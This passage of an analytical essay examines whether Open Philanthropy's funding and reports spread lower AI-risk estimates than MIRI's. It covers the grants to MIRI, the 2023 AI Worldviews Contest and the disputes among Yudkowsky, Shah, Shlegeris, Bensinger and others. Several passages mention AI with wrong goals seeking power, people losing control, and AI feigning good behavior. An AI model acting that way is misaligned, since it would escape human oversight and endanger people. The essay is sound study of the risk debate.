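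Other evidence supports him in part. Carlsmith moved above 10% in 2022, and Muehlhauser's inside view was much more pessimistic. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky published a range for the chance of AI takeover. He said in 2025 that the top of such a range would now be lower, perhaps about 50%, so it must have been higher in 2022. According to another commenter, Cotra acknowledged in footnotes to her 2020 report that advisers she respected expected AI sooner than she did. The funder's two best-known reports therefore seem to have been more reassuring than the opinions of many people around their authors.

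This narrows the gap with MIRI but probably does not close it. A risk estimate of 20% instead of 5% is still well below the 70% or 80% typical of MIRI's respondents.

### What the numbers suggest about influence

Open Philanthropy's staff arrived at a much lower risk and a much later date than Yudkowsky seemed to expect, which they would have had no reason to do if they had copied MIRI. Both groups thought that an AI with the wrong goals would probably seek power, and that people might permanently lose control. They differed most clearly on how suddenly AI would become dangerous, and the possibility of a slower takeoff was one of Carlsmith's reasons for a lower figure. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore seem to have adopted much of MIRI's argument but rejected, or at least doubted, one important part of it.

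Complete independence fits the evidence less well. People who had reached their views without MIRI or Bostrom might also have concluded that AI was dangerous, but it would be odd for them to describe the danger in such similar terms, and Karnofsky himself names the people he heard the argument from. Outsiders' views also tended to be much further from MIRI's. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost $100 million. Cotra's 2020 report had forecast a $1 billion run by 2025. But she had studied AI spending closely and could have reached that figure without drawing on the earlier thinkers.

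The olympiad comparison is similar but less certain. Yudkowsky said that superforecasters had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at only 1%. If so, Christiano's 8% was about three-quarters of the way from their estimate to Yudkowsky's 16% in log-odds, a scale that shows differences between small probabilities more clearly. But another commenter checked the published results and found that the superforecasters had put the chance at 5% or more. Starting from 5%, Christiano's estimate was only about two-fifths of the way to Yudkowsky's.

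The numbers don't rule out that the funder hired people who already held these views. The funder's views may also have been closer to FHI's than to MIRI's. The 10% that Shah attributed to the funder is the same as Ord's figure and close to what several FHI staff told Bensinger. People often choose 10% to mean "unlikely but serious", so the match is weak evidence of copying. Still, it makes Bostrom's colleagues a more likely source than MIRI for the funder's estimate of the danger.

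## How the funder's views reached grantees and the wider community

Open Philanthropy published estimates that AI would arrive later than Yudkowsky expected and that the danger was lower than MIRI's staff believed. Its funding could have led even people who never examined the reasons for those estimates to adopt them. Yudkowsky thinks it did, and people who had worked with Open Philanthropy or run it replied to his accusation in detail.

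### Yudkowsky's accusation

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky invited people to refute the belief behind his criticism of effective altruism's history. People often asked him about that history in private, and he felt guilty about criticizing people who had no chance to answer. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly those at Oxford, had overestimated how long AI would take to arrive and underestimated the risk of disaster. In his view, they had reached these beliefs by bad reasoning, let them control funding, and promoted them in public at the expense of sounder ones.

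His examples were Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports. He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the reports represented the funder's view, and that a worldview like this would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. MIRI should therefore argue from those premises if it wanted money.

Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if shown that, before ChatGPT, people who expected AI within 30 years or put the chance of ruin above 10% had real power over large sums, or that the funder had put its reputation behind such views. He would not count internal debate, talks by dissenters or forum posts by mid-level staff, because an organization can tolerate all of these without changing what it does.

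Yudkowsky also did not count Karnofsky's public statement that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 in the funder's favour. He compared it to a scene on a sinking ship, where one passenger is yelling at everyone to get to the lifeboats and a few are starting to listen. Then somebody in a much more expensive suit announces that, according to expert analysis, there is a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week. On this view, a mild warning from a respected person does harm if it replaces a stronger one. But if nobody was listening to the first passenger, the mild warning is an improvement. Yudkowsky thought it was unclear whether even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously without the funder. He believed that ChatGPT finally got people's attention, and that the funder's views then held them back.

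### How money can spread a belief

When a reader asked how a funder's attitude could spoil the work of well-meaning researchers, Yudkowsky blamed a combination of selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", which is a form of self-censorship. He had no estimate of how much each contributed. A funder can also persuade people, and these three mechanisms leave different evidence.

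Grantees may agree with a funder because it persuaded them or because it chose people who already agreed. Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants and half of them share the funder's view. If the funder supports 40 who share its view and 10 who don't, 80% of its grantees will agree with it, though none of them has changed their mind. People may also hide their disagreement with a funder, and the way to detect this is to compare anonymous answers with public statements.

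Rohin Shah had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley while Open Philanthropy was funding it. In his reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he accepted Yudkowsky's rough description of the funder's beliefs and agreed that some communities deferred heavily to the funder. But he guessed that this was mostly because its staff were known as good thinkers, and less because they controlled money. He saw just as much deference to Yudkowsky among rationalists, for similar reasons, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred. This kind of deference is closest to persuasion, since people do change their minds, but they adopt the conclusion without working through the argument.

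Shah also had evidence against self-censorship. He once asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and they refused to give it because they didn't want grantees to fit their opinions to the funder's. He found this frustrating, and argued that he and his colleagues were far too opinionated to adopt a funder's beliefs without question. He acknowledged that other researchers may have conformed anyway.

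Shah's account is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's, but both may be right, since they were probably dealing with different staff at different times. Yudkowsky's conversation almost certainly took place after Carlsmith had at least drafted his report, which came out in 2021, while Shah seems to be describing an earlier period. Refusing to answer would also have achieved much less once the reports were public, because any applicant could look up what the funder's researchers thought.

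### Forecasts and grants

Buck Shlegeris answered the accusation most directly. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than those Yudkowsky attributed to the funder. Many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, whether or not they considered them likely.

An example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a grantmaker gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and thinks that a dollar spent now will do five times as much good if it does. The early scenario then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of expected benefit, and the later ones contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. More than half of the expected benefit comes from a scenario that the grantmaker considers unlikely. So we can't infer much about which grants someone would make from a median estimate of 30 years.

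Shlegeris had documentary evidence for part of this. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was important to giving AI such a high priority, though AI would probably have been a focus area even if his estimate had been lower. Shlegeris believed staff treated the risk of disaster the same way, but offered no evidence for that.

Karnofsky defended the funder's decisions more than its predictions. He said that while overseeing its work on AI risk between 2016 and 2022, he had spent significant time asking what the funder should do if AI was ten, five or three years away. A 10% to 50% chance of AI arriving by 2036 had felt to him like plenty of reason to act urgently. He compared himself to a trader, who needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge, and puts much less work into predicting every price it might reach.

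Karnofsky also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions. Many of them wanted to spend more aggressively on alignment research and put less effort into policy, and some tried to maximize the amount of money given away. He said he wouldn't wish he had done more of this even if AI were now a year away. He is defending his own record, and he does not name the people he disagreed with. But he is right that someone can make a good decision despite a poor forecast, and an accusation about who controlled the money has to concern decisions rather than forecasts.

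Yudkowsky was unmoved, and said that if a funder tells researchers that AI is probably many years off and won't kill everyone, but offers to pay for some papers just in case, those papers tend to do more harm than good. Shlegeris called this a poor model of how the relevant staff thought. They were partly arguing about different things, because Shlegeris was explaining how the funder chose its grants, while Yudkowsky cared at least as much about what it told the public. On that point Shlegeris claimed only that the funder had encouraged people to plan for the possibility of AI within 30 years, and he admitted that this did not contradict Yudkowsky.

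Shah doubted that the funder had aimed to promote any particular estimate. He said it published its reports to advance the discussion, and they did not all agree. One gave considerably longer timelines than Cotra's, and Davidson's gave considerably shorter ones. Yudkowsky replied to another reader that he probably would not have objected if the funder had labelled Cotra's estimate as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on. A funder is unlikely to publish a year's work under that label, but Cotra partly met that standard by warning how uncertain she was.

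### The grants to MIRI

Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy's beliefs determined MIRI's chances of getting money. According to published records, Open Philanthropy made four large grants to MIRI, worth about $14.6 million in total.

| Date | Amount | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Doubts about MIRI's research, set against its early work on alignment and the chance that the doubts were mistaken |
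| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One very favorable review, and an aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | The combined judgments of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | The combined judgments of the same committee |

Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI's research thoroughly before its first grant to MIRI. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, all about "agent foundations", mathematical work on how a reliable reasoner would have to operate. Four of them were about how to give sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too long to check. Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei reviewed the four written papers, with two of them on each paper, and the funder also commissioned reviews from eight academics. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.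 At the end, the advisers and the staff in charge of the grant met for a day to compare impressions.

The reviewers mostly found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy concluded that the total output was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not think solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to making AI safe. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

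That last judgment is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's account. He says the funder assessed MIRI on the premise that AI was far off. But in 2016 the funder's advisers considered a scenario in which AI came soon, and one of their objections was that MIRI's research would be of little use in it. Deep learning has since advanced very quickly, so that objection now looks stronger. According to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), technical research was MIRI's main focus until about 2022, after which it turned to warning the public.

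Open Philanthropy also counted MIRI's pessimism in its favor. MIRI gave catastrophic accidents an unusually high probability, and Open Philanthropy considered it healthy for some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. It also credited MIRI with publicizing and sharpening the alignment problem, which MIRI had been writing about in depth since at least 2001, when very few others gave it much attention. The advisers and staff generally agreed that MIRI should receive some money in recognition of this. They also wrote that their conversations with MIRI had contributed to the decision to investigate AI risk, so the funder was paying MIRI partly for ideas the funder had itself adopted.

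Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they did not have time for enough discussion. If so, an unfavorable review is weak evidence about the research. Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It thought it could justify anything between that and nothing, and chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI." In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone connected this to a rumor that Open Philanthropy wanted people to think it did not take MIRI seriously, because academics had dismissed MIRI as cranks. The rumor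 is secondhand, and Open Philanthropy gave a milder reason, that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to endorse it fully.

Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI often communicated idiosyncratically and undiplomatically, and believed this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid to be associated with it. Anyone who read the page before applying for a grant could see that bluntness might count against them. This is the best documentary evidence that the funder gave people a reason to censor themselves, although the complaint was about MIRI's manner and not its estimate of the risk.

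MIRI (2016) welcomed the grant as the largest it had ever received and hoped that, with a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, it would help to double the research team again.

A year later Open Philanthropy increased its support, sooner than it had planned. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Most of the advisers' opinions still left the funder skeptical, but it now saw a better case that MIRI's research might be extremely valuable. It had also made more AI grants by then, so a larger one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

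Open Philanthropy let a committee on support for effective altruism set the size of its 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI. It said its view of the advantages and disadvantages had not changed much. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money would together provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

Despite Open Philanthropy's funding, MIRI neither adopted the funder's views nor kept quiet about its own. In 2021 MIRI's staff gave Bensinger much higher estimates of the danger than people elsewhere did, and that December Yudkowsky published his attack on Cotra's report. But MIRI was unlikely to give in, because it had existed for 16 years before the first grant and had other donors. A young researcher who depended on a single grant would have found it much harder to disagree in public.

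Open Philanthropy made the last of these four grants before Cotra posted her draft or Carlsmith published his report. The opinions in those reports may have been older, but the conversation Yudkowsky remembers must have been about later funding. Refusals and discouraging conversations are not usually made public, so this part of the accusation is hard to check.

MIRI has since found money elsewhere. In late 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $3.4 million in total, from about 350 donors and from $1.6 million in matching money provided by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Although this was well short of the target, it meant MIRI could campaign against developing superintelligence without its former main funder's approval.

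### A prize for disagreeing

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) invited essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It offered $225,000 for six winners. The contest succeeded a larger one planned by the Future Fund, a charity that collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They reasoned that if investors thought AI would soon make everyone rich, or kill everyone, they would have less reason to save and interest rates would be higher. The other first prize went to Quintin Pope, who rejected an argument associated with MIRI that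 human evolution gives reason to expect AI to leap suddenly beyond the methods that keep it safe.

The other winning entries were also mostly reassuring. David Wheaton put the chance that AI would feign good behavior by default below 1%, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the danger from comparable cases, and Alex Bates argued that forecasters who multiply uncertain probabilities tend to overstate the risk. Yudkowsky had criticized Carlsmith's calculation for understating it.

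Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters had been much less worried about AI than the funder's staff. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

Yudkowsky thought this outcome was predictable. He compared the winners to courtiers who criticize Stalin by saying the country needs two Stalins. He thought the funder wanted to look open to criticism, but that everyone could tell it would welcome criticism only from people who expected AI later and feared it less. He suggested that the superforecasters might also have guessed what the funder wanted to hear.

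There are good reasons to doubt the part about the superforecasters. The funder had not paid specifically for the tournament, which ended in October 2022, although that December it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research. One person replied to Yudkowsky that forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have moved closer to its views by predicting faster progress. Yudkowsky conceded that this made it somewhat more likely that the superforecasters had been honest and simply bad at predicting AI.

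The contest itself is harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy was already more worried about AI than most people, so most of those who disagreed with it were probably less worried. If half of the entries had argued for more concern and half for less, and the judges had chosen without regard to direction, the chance that all six winners would argue for less concern would have been about 1.6%. If 80% of the entries had argued for less concern, the chance would have been about 26%. We don't know how the other 129 entries were divided, so we cannot tell whether the result reflects bias among the judges or the mix of entries.

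Schukraft warned readers that the judges did not accept every argument in the winning essays, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other essays. One of the organizers later said the winners were more skeptical of the risk than the judges, and that their essays had not changed the judges' minds very much. Some readers still took the prizes as a sign of the funder's own views. One was upset that the funder seemed to be losing its sense of urgency just when the problem was most urgent. A funder can therefore spread a belief its own staff don't hold, if people assume it agrees with whatever it rewards.

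The contest is the clearest case of Open Philanthropy's money publicizing lower estimates of the danger. But it took place after ChatGPT's release, so it falls outside the period Yudkowsky asked about.

Shazeda Ahmed and other outside scholars examined such prizes in a 2024 article in *First Monday*, along with forecasting, research, and the forums and career advice through which people enter the field. They argued that effective altruists, believers in the importance of the far future and people who study existential risk had merged into one AI safety community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. This supports the view that the funder and the earlier thinkers were never very separate. But a study of a community's culture cannot show what its members would have believed without the money, and it does not distinguish between the funder persuading people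 and choosing people who already agreed.

### The argument of April 2026

The dispute resumed in April 2026, when someone asked Rob Bensinger of MIRI why he thought it only about 55% likely that effective altruism had done more good than harm to the world's chances with AI. He answered on X that effective altruists had been major early sources of money and staff for two leading AI companies. He also said that a group around Dario Amodei and Open Philanthropy were too calculating about how they presented their opinions. He claimed that they played down their fears to look respectable and dismissed arguments about future dangers by demanding evidence that only a disaster could supply.

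Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. He pointed out that Karnofsky had publicly called the situation terrifying and that Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going really badly. He then turned the accusation on MIRI, which he said had introduced the founders of DeepMind to their investors, interested Sam Altman and Elon Musk in AI, and excited Silicon Valley about superintelligence. He added that people often told him his writing had made them take AI risk seriously after MIRI had put them off.

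Each man blamed the other's side for helping to start the race to build AI. If these accusations are even half right, both the funder and the earlier thinkers had a large influence on the AI companies, though neither got the result it wanted. Bensinger denied that MIRI had, on balance, made powerful AI arrive sooner. He said that in his 13 years there, fear of speeding up AI had constrained everything he wrote.

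Shlegeris thought both men were badly confused. He thought Alexander was blaming MIRI far too much, and he accused Bensinger of crediting the funder's AI researchers with beliefs closer to those of Anthropic's leaders. He said the researchers had worried about superintelligence enough to study it in detail for years, and that he had never felt any pressure from them to play down his own concerns. Shlegeris talks regularly with the researchers, so he is well placed to know what they believe, but they may have been less likely to pressure him than anyone else.

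Bensinger and Alexander then each withdrew part of what they had said. Bensinger apologized for sounding harsher than he intended and for grouping people together sloppily. He said he already believed that many past and present staff at the funder had very reasonable views, and he was unsure how to divide the blame among the funder, Oxford, MIRI and the rationalists. He still held that people in and around Open Philanthropy had helped create a culture of caution and reassurance that damaged public discussion of AI. Alexander took back his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had treated remarks by several of its staff as official policy, and he accepted that his complaint should have been about particular people and another group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

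Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, was the most critical of the funder. He thought Bensinger's description was exaggerated but reasonably close to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of those who now run Coefficient Giving. He also said the funder had stopped supporting almost everyone who warned about AI as openly as MIRI did. Shlegeris called this a poor summary, although he regretted that Habryka's own organization had lost its funding. Habryka answered that the funding decisions were largely meant to punish people who did not communicate as strategically as Dustin Moskovitz wanted.

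In an earlier discussion, Habryka had described how such pressure might work. Nobody would tell applicants to avoid strange or controversial statements, but those who made them would get less and less money until they stopped or lost it all. Another critic, who was much more comfortable with political caution than Habryka, agreed that there was pressure to conform and recalled the funder trying to restrain people who wanted to warn policymakers bluntly about AI.

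This is the strongest testimony for self-censorship, but Habryka had lost funding and said he was partly speculating. It also concerns a different pressure from the one Yudkowsky described. An applicant who fears embarrassing a donor has a reason to sound moderate and avoid controversy, but no particular reason to expect AI in 30 years. Habryka thought, too, that much of the influence over effective altruists had moved to Anthropic. He estimated, based on his own judgment of people's talent, that more than half of the movement's safety talent worked there, and he considered working for a company one of the strongest reasons people defer to it.

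It has also become harder for a rejected applicant to tell whether Open Philanthropy's staff disliked the work or Good Ventures had ruled it out. For years, as a commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* pointed out, Good Ventures almost never rejected a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, so a refusal normally meant that the staff preferred other grants. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Even so, Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, said that millions of dollars were still available for one kind of work on catastrophic risks from AI, and that the staff had found only a few projects good enough to recommend despite years of searching.
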